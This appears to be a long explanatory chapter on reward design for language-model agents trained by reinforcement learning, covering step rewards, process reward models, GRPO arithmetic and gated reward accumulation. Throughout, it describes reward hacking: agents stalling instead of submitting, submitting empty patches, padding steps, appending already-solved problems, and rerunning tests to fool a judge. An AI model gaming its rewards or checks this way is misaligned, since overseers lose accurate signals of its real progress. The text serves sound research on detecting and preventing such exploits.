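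A low completion rate can have causes other than reward hacking. Limited to 15 turns, DeepSeek-R1 submitted in 18.8% of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 19.6%, though neither had trained on these rewards. The small model's decline is stronger evidence, because its completion rate fell from 47.6% to nearly zero while its reward rose. When Sun and colleagues trained the same model on the same tasks but withheld the step rewards from attempts that submitted nothing or an empty patch, its completion rate rose to 93.8%. Model size and the choice of algorithm therefore can't explain the collapse on their own.

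In one failed attempt, on the Python astronomy library Astropy, the agent ran `grep`, a text-search command, three times to look for the faulty function, although the issue named the module that contains it. In its first nine turns, the agent asked for the right file four times and changed nothing. In another failed attempt, on the mathematics library SymPy, it twice tried to open a Windows path from the error message in the issue, although the container ran Linux. It then printed the working directory and listed some folders and the installed packages.

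Sun and colleagues describe such commands as safe, meaning that they are easy to call correctly and do nothing to fix the bug. Editing is riskier under these rules because a successful edit earns no more than a successful listing, and an edit with invalid arguments loses the 0.1 for execution.

### Why the agent missed a better-paid strategy

The agent's final behavior did not maximize its reward. By searching until the turn limit, it earned at most 4.0. It could have earned 5.0 by submitting an empty patch on the last turn, or 6.0 by making one careless edit before submitting. A designer who worked out the highest-reward strategy in advance would have expected the agent to stall for 14 turns and then submit something.

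The way GRPO compares attempts probably explains this gap, though Sun and colleagues don't discuss it. Suppose the model makes four attempts at one task. It submits a failing patch on turn 5 of the first, an empty patch on turn 8 of the second, and nothing in the other two.

| Attempt | Total reward | Advantage | Outcome reward alone | Advantage from outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing patch on turn 5 | 2.0 | −1.10 | 0 | +1.51 |
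| Empty patch on turn 8 | 2.2 | −0.89 | −1 | +0.30 |
| No submission | 4.0 | +1.00 | −2 | −0.90 |
| No submission | 4.0 | +1.00 | −2 | −0.90 |

With the step rewards included, the update makes the two attempts that submitted less likely and the two that did not more likely. The group contains no late submission, so the model cannot learn from it that submitting on turn 15 earns the most reward. Instead, the model learns to submit less often in general, unless it already treats the last turn differently.

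After enough of these updates, the agent rarely submits at any point, including the last turn. At a completion rate of 1.4%, a group of eight attempts has an 11% chance of containing at least one submission. This creates a new sparsity problem, because the agent makes too few late submissions to learn that they earn more.

### Three mismatches between the rewards

Sun and colleagues attribute the collapse to mismatches in difficulty, size and goal between the step rewards and the outcome reward.

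The agent can earn step rewards on almost every turn, but it almost never earns the 10 points for solving a task. Sun and colleagues add that the outcome reward was therefore steadily negative and gave the model nothing useful to learn from. That is true for repairing bugs, but the model could still learn about submitting from the outcome reward, which had different values for no submission, an empty patch and a failing patch. The untrained model often produced all three. In the example above, the outcome reward alone would have encouraged the two attempts that submitted, but the step rewards reversed this.

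The mismatch in size can be estimated from the benchmark results. At the start, 52.4% of attempts submitted nothing, 28.0% submitted an empty patch, 19.4% submitted a failing patch and 0.2% solved the task. The average outcome reward fell from about −1.31 at that point to about −1.98 after 100 updates of direct accumulation. The agent lost 0.68 points per attempt by no longer submitting, which it could recover with fewer than two extra search turns.

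By this estimate, smaller step rewards might have prevented the collapse. If a clean turn earned 0.04 instead of 0.4, the agent would have a clear reason to submit. It would total −1.4 if it searched for 15 turns without submitting, but 0.2 if it submitted a failing patch on turn 5.

Verma argues against this kind of fix in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the book that describes the failed SWE-bench runs. Another agent in the book received a reward that added points for good behavior to points for correct answers. At step 1,302, its total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. Verma blames the reward's structure, because each part adds points independently of the others, and expects that adjusting the weights would only move the exploit elsewhere.

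GRPO's arithmetic gives this argument some support. Suppose every attempt in a group submits a failing patch, some on turn 5 and some on turn 15. They all get the same outcome reward, so only the step rewards differ, and the longer attempts score higher. GRPO divides these differences by their standard deviation, which cancels their scale, so a step reward of 0.04 gives the same advantages as one of 0.4. Even with the smaller reward, the agent would learn to fill its turns with searches before submitting. On hard tasks, nearly every group consists of failing attempts like these.

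But Verma's claim is too strong for the collapse that Sun and colleagues observed. Smaller weights would have removed the incentive not to submit, and an agent that wastes turns can still learn from the occasional success, but only if it eventually submits.

Changing the weights does not remove the third mismatch, which is in the goal. The rules reward well-formed commands that run without errors, but an agent can run hundreds of these without getting any closer to a repair, and it can recover from a badly formed one. The designer chose these rules because a program can check them easily and because people expect competent agents to satisfy them. That expectation holds for agents that are trying to fix the bug, but rewarding the commands directly can train an agent to produce them without trying to fix it.

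### Paying for activity in other tasks

A chemistry experiment produced a similar failure with a different kind of reward. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions by calling tools, such as one that looks up a compound's molecular weight. Each question came with a reference list of the correct calls, 3.15 on average. In one version of the training, the reward at the end of an attempt depended only on how many of the reference calls the agent had made. It included no penalty for extra calls and no credit for the answer itself.

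The agent learned to make an average of 18.33 tool calls per question, about half of them to tools it had already used. It found 98% of the correct tools, but only about 20% of its calls were correct, and in 97% of attempts it ran out of budget without giving an answer. Dariani and colleagues then changed the reward to also count precision, so that unnecessary calls lowered the score. The average fell to between 3.06 and 3.16 calls, and every attempt ended with an answer.

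This reward arrived at the end of the attempt, so the failure doesn't depend on rewarding each turn. In both experiments, the agent could raise its reward by continuing to act and lost too little reward by not finishing. But the chemistry fix is hard to apply to software repair. Dariani and colleagues could penalize unnecessary calls because they had a list of the necessary ones. A reference patch identifies the files the developers changed, but not which searches an agent needs to find them.

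Poorly chosen step rewards can also hurt performance without causing a complete collapse. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on simulated customer service conversations. Their first rewards for individual turns lowered performance by up to 14 percentage points. To fix this, they first use recorded attempts to check how well each proposed reward separates good attempts from bad ones. A check like this might have exposed the problem with giving a reward of 0.4 for any valid command, since failed attempts contain plenty of valid commands too. But it needs successful attempts for comparison, and Sun and colleagues' model produced almost none.

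Another precaution is to limit the total reward an agent can get for activity. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), the agent receives 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a maximum of 1. The outcome reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The limit is meant to stop the model from repeating meaningless calls, and it ensures that a failed attempt cannot outscore a successful one.

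Sun and colleagues' experiment already had that guarantee, and it was not enough. With 15 turns at 0.4 each, a failed attempt could earn at most 6.0, while a successful one earned more than 10. The trouble came from comparing failures with each other, because hardly any group contained a success. The limit in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* only partly addresses this problem. An agent gains nothing from an eleventh call, but a failed attempt with ten calls still ranks above one with two.

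*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses no step rewards and penalizes the agent for every turn beyond a set number, so searching for longer can never raise the score. In a group where every attempt fails, the update favors the attempts that stopped sooner, which counteracts the behavior that Sun and colleagues saw. But if the threshold is too low, the penalty will discourage the long investigations that hard bugs require.

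### The echo trap

Sun and colleagues compare their agent's repeated searches to the *echo trap*, a term from *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In an echo trap, a model keeps repeating a pattern that once earned a reward, until its behavior loses variety and its performance often collapses.

Wang and colleagues trained small language models on simple games and a simulated online shop. In one game, the model chooses between two slot machines named Dragon and Phoenix. Phoenix always pays 0.15, while Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time, so Dragon pays more on average. Before training, the model gave varied guesses about what the names might imply. After 150 updates, it produced near-identical sentences such as "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and gave no reason for the choice.

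The spread of rewards within a group often narrows before performance falls, which makes it an early warning sign. In one training run on a game about crossing a slippery frozen lake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward did not collapse until around step 90. Erratic changes in the model's entropy can be another warning sign. Sudden spikes in the size of the updates came later, and the model was unlikely to recover after them.

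A model can fall into repetition without any step reward to exploit, because it trains on its own attempts and they become more alike. The comparison with Sun and colleagues' agent is therefore only partly right. They attribute the echo trap to reward hacking and badly combined rewards, but none of Wang and colleagues' games rewarded the model for being active. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, each action gave a reward of -0.1. In the frozen lake game, the model received 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Training collapsed in both games under at least one algorithm.

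The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Wang and colleagues delayed or prevented collapse by training only on the tasks with the widest spread of rewards, usually the top quarter. This filter would probably not have helped Sun and colleagues' agent. In the example with four attempts, the rewards differ widely because the agent submitted in only two of them, so the filter would keep that group and the model would learn from it not to submit.

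Chen and colleagues found what they also call an echo trap in a 4-billion-parameter software agent trained with EvoTrainer, their system for automating such experiments. The average attempt grew from about 37 turns to 76.3, and the number of attempts their filter flagged as degenerate rose from 23 to 194. Yet the validation score improved from 29.7 to 33.3, so someone who looked only at the score would have kept the model. Chen and colleagues rejected it and used a different version.

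Their filter flags attempts that last more than 60 turns and earn no reward for correctness, fail without editing anything, or give up within three turns. It would also count a long but honest attempt at a hard bug as degenerate, so some of the increase may reflect longer attempts. Even so, this case is harder to detect than the one Sun and colleagues describe, where the completion rate made the problem obvious within 25 updates.

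*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, describes "template collapse", in which the model's reasoning no longer depends on the task. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, does not detect this collapse because it stays high as long as the reasoning varies from one attempt to the next.

One way to detect template reasoning is to calculate how likely the model would have been to write a given piece of reasoning for each task in the batch. If the reasoning responds to its own task, that task should usually be the most likely source. If the model is using a template, the correct task comes first only as often as chance would predict, about 1.6% of the time with 64 tasks. Across training runs, the best measure of this kind had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

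*RAGEN-2* traces template collapse to groups of attempts that all earn similar rewards. In these groups, the update comes mostly from the algorithm's regularization terms, which keep the model's outputs varied and the model close to its starting point. These terms act the same way on every task, so they gradually erase the differences between the model's responses to different tasks. Training only on tasks with a wide spread of rewards helped in most experiments. With one common algorithm, it raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%.

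Sun and colleagues' agent may have had a similar problem, since they report that it ran much the same commands on unrelated bugs. But their run doesn't fully fit the explanation in *RAGEN-2*, because they had removed the term that keeps the model close to its starting point, which had made early runs unstable. Their step rewards offer a more direct explanation, since listing a folder earned 0.4 whatever the bug was.

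## How agents exploit trained models that judge each step

A process reward model is a model trained to score single steps. A fixed rule might reward every command that runs without errors, whether or not it helps repair the bug. A process reward model can use the context of the command, so it could give a high score to the search that locates the faulty function and a low score to the same search run a third time.

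A model trained to judge each step makes mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more common, including behavior the judge scores too highly. Most of the detailed evidence of this problem comes from mathematics, where researchers can easily check the final answer and compare it with the judge's scores. Only a few teams have studied it in software.

### How a judge learns to score

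A process reward model is usually a language model fine-tuned on labeled steps. Human labels are expensive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) report in *ScalePRM* that the most widely used set has 800,000 of them but covers only 12,000 mathematics problems. They instead had a language model check each solution 16 times and labeled each step by majority vote. Their own labels for 788 steps matched the majority vote 89% of the time and a single check 76% of the time.

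Steps are harder to label in software tasks than in math. A line of algebra is right or wrong, but opening a file is only more or less useful, and its usefulness may depend on what the agent does 20 turns later.

*SWE-TRACE* addresses this with a separate rubric for each task. A language model reads the issue, the repository and the tests, then lists weighted criteria. The criteria cover which files or functions matter, what kind of change the agent should make, and whether the agent works in a sensible order and within a reasonable number of steps. For the Django username bug, a rubric might require the agent to find both validator classes and change both patterns.

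The judge scores how well a trajectory meets each criterion, and the weighted sum is a number s between 0 and 1. It learns from pairs of trajectories. In some pairs, only one trajectory passes the tests. In others, a second language model, which stays fixed, picks the one that follows the rubric better. Training minimizes

−log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

where s⁺ is the score of the better trajectory, s⁻ is the score of the worse one, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the better trajectory's score pulls ahead.

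During reinforcement learning, this judge scores only finished attempts, although *SWE-TRACE* calls it a process reward model. The reward combines its score with the test result:

- A failed attempt gets (1 − γ)s.
- A successful attempt gets γ + (1 − γ)s.

The constant γ lies between 0.5 and 1. If it is 0.8, failed attempts get rewards between 0 and 0.2 and successful ones between 0.8 and 1, so a failed attempt always gets less than a successful one, whatever score the judge gives it.

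This protection disappears when every attempt in a group fails. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor of 1 − γ just as it cancels the size of a step reward, so the judge's scores alone determine what the model learns from the hardest tasks. Some designers instead count the judge's score only when an attempt succeeds, or reduce its weight as training goes on.

### What judges have achieved in software

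*SWE-TRACE* compares training with and without the rubric on SWE-bench Verified, starting both versions from the same model.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (starting point) | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on test results | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on test results and rubric | 38.9% | 63.5% |

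The rubric added 2.7 and 2.4 points, or about 13 and 12 of the 500 tasks. It also cut tokens per task by about 10%, so these models did not learn to pad their attempts, perhaps because the rubric includes a step budget. Some of the gain may come from extra information, because the model that writes the rubrics sees the tests and other task data. A rubric can therefore point to the right file even when the issue does not.

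The same judge was more useful after training, when it chose among several actions that the 30-billion-parameter model proposed at each turn. This raised the model's score from 63.5% to 71.2%. Running several complete attempts and choosing among them gave a score of 69.9% and took 64 minutes per task, compared with 37 minutes when the judge chose each action. The smaller model gained only 1.8 points from the judge's guidance.

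*SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan, 2026) used the same kind of guidance with a simpler judge and got a worse result. The judge's training data came from attempts at 1,794 SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified set. Fixed rules labeled each action, giving credit for running without an error, opening relevant files, changing the right file, improving the test results and not repeating earlier actions. The judge learned from more than 15,000 examples to predict these labels.

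On 100 tasks, an agent using GPT-5 mini solved 57% without the judge and 51% with it, a difference that could be chance. With the judge, the average attempt fell from 15.2 steps to 12.2, but its cost rose from 2.9 to 5.3 cents. The judge's scores are stronger evidence of a problem, since they averaged 0.4894 on solved tasks and 0.4818 on unsolved ones. The judge had learned to recognize tidy work, which was almost as common in failed attempts as in successful ones.

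This experiment involved no reinforcement learning, so the agent could not learn which steps the judge scored highly. Training on these scores would probably have done more harm, because an agent could raise them without solving more tasks.

### Why adding up scores goes wrong

Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step onward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that this sum can make even a good judge harmful. They trained a judge on the human-labeled mathematics steps and used it to train language models on about 8,000 problems.

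One example is a nine-step solution with a wrong answer. The model plans how to solve the problem in the first three steps and attempts it in the other six, going wrong at step 5. The judge scored the steps sensibly, giving negative scores to all four incorrect ones.

| Step | Judge's score | Sum from this step on | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
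| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards gives this wrong solution a positive total of 2.54. The update encourages the planning steps and discourages everything after them, including two correct steps. Over many updates, the model learns to plan without solving the problem.

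Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. The lowest score in this example is −0.70, at step 7. Steps 1 through 7 each get −0.70 because they helped lead to that score, and later steps get zero. In training, PURE uses a smooth approximation of this rule. Using the minimum also removes the reward for adding steps. Ten steps that score 0.9 each add up to 9 and twenty add up to 18, but the minimum is 0.9 in both cases, and an extra step can only leave it unchanged or lower it.

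With the sum of the step scores, training of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Using known answers for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this. With the minimum step score, the model did about as well as one trained on known answers, which averaged 48.3%, and reached the same accuracy in roughly 30% of the training steps. This comparison uses the best saved version of each model.

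The run that used the minimum still collapsed later. At step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the judge's scores kept rising. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The minimum penalizes a solution for its worst step, and a reply without any mathematics has no bad step. This judge also scores each step without access to what follows, so its scores could not reflect the fact that no solution came later.

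Combining the minimum with known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of its five-point lead over training on known answers alone came from one benchmark, AMC23. In another run with the same mixture but doubled judge scores, training collapsed at step 365. The model had started producing long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, so both the judge and the answer check rewarded them.

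The minimum rule suits mathematics better than software repair. One false step usually invalidates a proof, but a software agent can make a bad edit, see a test fail and undo it. If the judge gave the bad edit a low score, the rule would discourage every step up to that edit and give no credit for the recovery. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the rule on software.

### Longer solutions, shorter solutions and borrowed ones

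Models can also exploit a reward that averages the step scores, even though an average, unlike a sum, does not grow with the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward based 40% on the share of steps the judge marked correct and 60% on the judge's verdict on the whole solution. The model learned to split easy operations into smaller steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but took 39 steps later, spreading simple additions over several lines.

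Extra correct steps raise the score by diluting the wrong ones. With one wrong step, 18 of 19 steps are correct in the short version (94.7%) and 38 of 39 in the long one (97.4%). The difference adds only 0.01 to the reward. But if every solution in a group gets the same verdict, only the step scores distinguish them, and GRPO scales up even small differences.

Rahman and colleagues saw the opposite result with a method that divides each step's reward by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a solution written as one large step could earn 1. The model soon put entire solutions into a single step. The judge still tried to divide the text into parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough to keep the model's reward high.

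The most damaging exploit appeared when the reward was only the judge's overall verdict, without step scores. The model learned to attempt the given problem, then append a different problem that it could already solve. The judge evaluated the appended solution and gave full marks. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero.

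Simple format rules stopped this. A solution earned no reward unless it contained exactly one answer with nothing after it. With these rules, the model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on known answers. Training with a judge can therefore work better than training on known answers, at least in mathematics and once the designers have found and blocked the exploits.

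A software agent could do something similar, for example by adding a small function with its own passing tests and presenting those results as evidence of the repair. But the format rules have no simple equivalent in software, where a repair can legitimately touch many files.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, found that repetition was the main exploit when they trained a mathematics model with two existing types of judge. One type labels each step separately, and the other learns to rank neighboring steps. With both types, the reward rose quickly while answers grew longer, became almost entirely repetitive and were correct less often.

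Their alternative, conditional reward modeling, trains the judge to estimate h(t), the probability that step t is the one where the solution goes irreversibly wrong, given that it was sound until then. The probability that a solution with T steps is still sound at the end is

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

Each step earns log(1 − h(t)), where h(t) is the estimated chance that the step ruins the solution. These rewards add up to log S(T), the logarithm of the estimated chance of a correct answer. No step can earn more than zero, because 1 − h(t) is at most 1. If h(t) is 1% at every step, ten steps total −0.10 and forty total −0.40. Zhang and colleagues can therefore add up the rewards without encouraging the agent to pad its work with extra steps.

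Their model's accuracy kept improving during training, and its answers did not become repetitive. Trained without known answers, it scored 77.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 76.0% for PURE and 76.2% for a model trained on known answers. It solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, while PURE solved 8 and the model trained on known answers solved 9.

This judge also depends on there being a point of no return. A software agent rarely reaches one before its turns run out, because it can restore any file it has damaged. A version for software would also have to estimate the chance of recovery.

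### Tests run for the judge's benefit

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent that learned to stage evidence for a judge. The agent explores the repository and writes a plan. The system then divides the attempt into phases, such as locating the fault or repairing it, and uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to write the conditions each phase should meet. Programs check the conditions that are simple enough, and a language model judges the rest.

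One such condition requires repeated attempts to fix and retest the code. An agent can appear to meet it by running the same test command several times without changing anything in between. The judge may then approve the stage based on the repeated testing.

The basic reward depends on whether the attempt passed the final tests and whether the stage met its conditions.

| | Stage approved | Stage not approved |
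|---|---|---|
| Attempt passes the tests | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Attempt fails the tests | −0.8 | −1.2 |

Separate rules penalize repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar tricks. A step that breaks a rule gets −1, or its basic reward if that is lower. Following the rules adds no reward, so the agent cannot collect rewards by producing well-formed commands, as Sun and colleagues' agent did to raise its total. The system also uses only the test result, not the judge, when some but fewer than 75% of the attempts at a task succeed, because the tests already provide a useful comparison.

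Wang and colleagues tested the penalties by training a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without them. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 44.0% to 56.0% with the penalties, but only to 49.4% without them. The model trained without penalties issued 66.8% more repeated commands than before training, as well as commands that only printed text. This behavior almost disappeared when the penalties were used.

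Even the model that exploited the judge improved its test score by 5.4 points. As with Chen and colleagues' EvoTrainer agent, a higher score did not mean that the agent was behaving well.

The penalties do not fully remove the incentive to stage tests. In a failed attempt, a repeated test that fools the judge gets −1, while an honest step in an unapproved stage gets −1.2. The agent stopped staging tests anyway, perhaps because the penalized commands still scored lower than the other steps in approved stages.

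Penalties also cover only the tricks that designers anticipate. When Cheng and colleagues stopped rewarding repetitive solutions to math problems, the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed. A software agent might likewise avoid a penalty for repeated commands by changing a harmless argument each time it reruns a test. Wang and colleagues didn't report this, but longer training gives a model more chances to find such variations.

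### Which mistakes an agent exploits

The experiments so far show that models exploit some of the mistakes judges make, but they can't show which kinds of mistakes matter most, because nobody knows the correct score for each step. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a program can calculate the correct score exactly. In this task, a policy allows or blocks a computer operation based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and the model has to explain which features determined the decision.

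Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, the program can find every minimal set of features that settles the decision. An explanation scores well if it includes the features that matter and leaves out the others. Arunkumar and colleagues then built judges with specific faults and used each one to train the same 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the table shows two scores, they come from two separate runs.

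| Fault in the judge | True score after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Accepts any list of features that settles the decision, however padded | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards relevant features and ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
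| Cannot distinguish some related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 |

Training against the two judges that ignored padding led to clear reward hacking. One judge gave the trained model 0.940 when its true score was 0.667. The model had learned to cite nearly every feature, and in one case it cited eight when only three mattered.

Frequent random errors lowered the true score by about as much, but the noisy judges also scored the trained model lower than it deserved, so a designer would have seen that something was wrong. The judge that checked only the decision failed because it gave almost every answer full marks, which left the model with no score differences to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

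Some judges gave wrong scores but did little or no harm, because they still ranked the explanations nearly correctly. The language model's scores were too high at first, averaging 0.884 for explanations whose true average was 0.731. Training with it still worked as well as training with a perfect judge. GRPO compares attempts with each other, so adding the same amount to every score does not affect training.

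Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that the dangerous mistakes are those in which a judge gives too much reward to behavior that the agent can easily produce. The mathematics judges that rewarded "Thank you" or an appended problem made this kind of mistake, as did the software judge that accepted repeated tests.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the original runs, the model's true score was 0.218 points lower with the judge that accepted any sufficient list than with a perfect judge. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, it was only 0.017 to 0.096 points lower. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations, but none accounted for the smaller drop. The task is also far simpler than repairing a repository, and they trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters.

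They recommend testing the judge before training by giving it pairs of answers whose correct order is known and measuring how often it prefers the worse one. The judge that accepted any sufficient list preferred the worse answer 21% of the time. For software, a designer could insert pointless test runs or extra searches into recorded attempts and check whether the scores rise. This test requires no successful attempts, so it is practical for weak models, but it can detect only the tricks that the designer thinks of.

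### Training each step on a forecast

Most of these methods let some reward from later in an attempt influence earlier steps. This is useful when an early search leads to a repair, but it can also teach an agent to set up a reward hack several turns in advance. *MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) removes this influence by training the agent at each step only on the immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

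Suppose an agent writes its own tests, then writes code, and earns a reward of 1 if the code passes. If its code passes weak tests 90% of the time and thorough ones 50% of the time, ordinary reinforcement learning favors weak tests, because the reward for passing also reinforces the step that wrote the tests. *MONA* trains that step only on the overseer's estimate. If the overseer scores thorough tests 0.8 and weak ones 0.2, the agent learns to write thorough tests, even though its code will then fail more often.

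The agent can still plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes as useful, which limits performance as well as cheating. With ordinary training, an agent could eventually learn to use an unusual search that regularly leads to successful repairs twenty turns later. It could not learn this with *MONA* if the overseer saw no value in the search. This limitation is more serious in long software tasks, because the useful steps are often far from the final test.

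*MONA* also doesn't correct the overseer's own mistakes. Its stated aim is to replace hacking that takes several steps with hacking within a single step, which is easier to address. In Cheng and colleagues' nine-step example, the first planning step would get 0.97 instead of the sum of 2.54, but planning would still score higher than a risky attempt at the solution. The overseer would have to notice that a fourth planning step brings the answer no closer. Similarly, an overseer who believes that each rerun of a test helps the repair will still reward rerunning it.

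## Paying step rewards only when the outcome is good enough

Sun and colleagues trained an agent that stopped submitting its work because it could collect step rewards without finishing. Their remedy, Gated Reward Accumulation, gives step rewards only to attempts with a good enough outcome, without changing the size of any reward. This kind of rule, called a gate, counts a lower-priority reward only when a higher-priority one reaches a threshold.

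### The gating rule

Each reward has a priority, and a reward that controls others also has a threshold.

| Reward | Possible values | Priority | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | −2, −1, 0, 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Output format | 0, 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Successful tool call | 0, 0.1 | 1 | none |
| Choice of tool | 0.1, 0.2 | 1 | none |

A reward R_i keeps its value if a higher-priority reward R_j reaches its threshold g_j, and counts as zero if R_j < g_j.

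The outcome reward arrives only at the end, so the training program scores the whole attempt afterwards:

1. The verifier tests the patch and assigns an outcome reward.
2. If that reward is below 0, the agent submitted nothing or an empty patch. The program sets all the step rewards to zero, and the attempt keeps only its penalty.
3. Otherwise, the program goes through the turns. A turn whose output doesn't parse earns nothing. Any other turn earns its usual step rewards.
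4. The program adds the step rewards to the outcome reward, and GRPO compares the total with the totals of other attempts at the same task.

Sun and colleagues print a slightly different formula, which closes the gate when R_j is less than *or equal to* the threshold. A failing patch earns exactly 0, so with a threshold of 0 the printed formula would withhold step rewards from every patch that fails the tests. But their text describes a gate that closes only on missing and empty patches, and their descriptions of all four thresholds they tested fit only "less than". Only the format reward needs "less than or equal to", because output that doesn't parse earns exactly 0 and has to close the gate. This exception matters little in practice, since a tool call that doesn't parse can't run anyway.

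The table below applies the four thresholds to the attempts from the earlier example, again assuming that step rewards add up over the turns. The main experiment used a threshold of 0. With a threshold of −2, every attempt receives its step rewards, so the totals are the same as with direct accumulation.

| Attempt | −2 | −1 | 0 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for 15 turns and never submits | 4.0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
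| Searches for 14 turns, then submits an empty patch | 5.0 | 5.0 | −1 | −1 |
| Submits a failing patch on turn 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Searches for 13 turns, makes one wrong edit, then submits | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Submits a correct patch on turn 5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

With a threshold of 0, an agent that never submits gets −2 instead of 4.0, so it has a strong reason to finish. In the earlier example group, one attempt submitted a failing patch on turn 5, one submitted an empty patch and two submitted nothing. Direct accumulation gave them advantages of −1.10, −0.89, +1.00 and +1.00. With the gate, the advantages are +1.68, −0.15, −0.76 and −0.76, so the update now favors the attempt that changed the code and submitted it.

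Padding still raises the reward of any attempt that passes the gate, because each extra search adds 0.4 as before. An agent that wastes 13 turns and then makes one careless edit earns 6.0, three times as much as an agent that submits its failing patch on turn 5.

### More submissions, most of them empty

Sun and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same 457 tasks as before, now with the gate. The table shows its results on SWE-bench Verified. The share of empty patches is the completion rate minus the modification rate.

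| Updates | Completion | Modification | Empty patches | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 19.6% | 28.0% | 0.2% |
| 25 | 67.0% | 23.8% | 43.2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 79.0% | 22.2% | 56.8% | 0.2% |
| 75 | 93.8% | 22.4% | 71.4% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 80.6% | 17.2% | 63.4% | 0.2% |

The gate prevented the collapse. With direct accumulation, the completion rate fell to 9.0% by update 75, and with the gate it reached 93.8%. But the agent did not get better at fixing bugs. It solved 0.2% of the tasks, or one in 500, before training and at every later check.

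The agent had mostly learned to submit empty patches. Completion rose by 46.2 percentage points in the first 75 updates, and empty patches account for 43.4 of those points. The paper's abstract reports a completion rate of 93.8% and a modification rate of 23.8%, but these come from different points in training. By update 100, the agent was changing the code less often than before training.

Results were somewhat better on the Linux kernel benchmark. Completion rose from 22.0% to 86.0% by update 75 and modification from 12.0% to 42.0%, so the agent learned to edit more often there. But empty patches also rose, from 10% to 44% of attempts, and the agent solved none of the 50 tasks.

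The outcome reward helps explain why the agent submits empty patches. An empty patch scores one point higher than no submission and takes only a single command. The average outcome reward rose from about −1.31 to −0.82 by update 75, almost entirely because the agent more often submitted an empty patch instead of nothing.

This is only part of the explanation, because a single careless edit before submitting would have raised the agent's total from −1 to 6.0. As with direct accumulation, the agent missed the highest-reward strategy. Sun and colleagues don't discuss why, but editing is probably too hard for this model to learn quickly. An edit needs a real file path, valid line numbers and code to insert, while the submit command needs none of these. A designer could remove the advantage of submitting an empty patch by giving it −2 as well, but the model would then have one less difference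 between failed attempts to learn from.

### Choosing the threshold

Sun and colleagues repeated the training with each of the four thresholds and tracked the completion and modification rates. With a threshold of −2, both rates fell to zero after 75 updates, much as they had under direct accumulation. With a threshold of 10, which allows step rewards only for solved tasks, both rates improved, but more slowly than with −1. Sun and colleagues conclude that step rewards can be useful on long tasks if a gate controls them.

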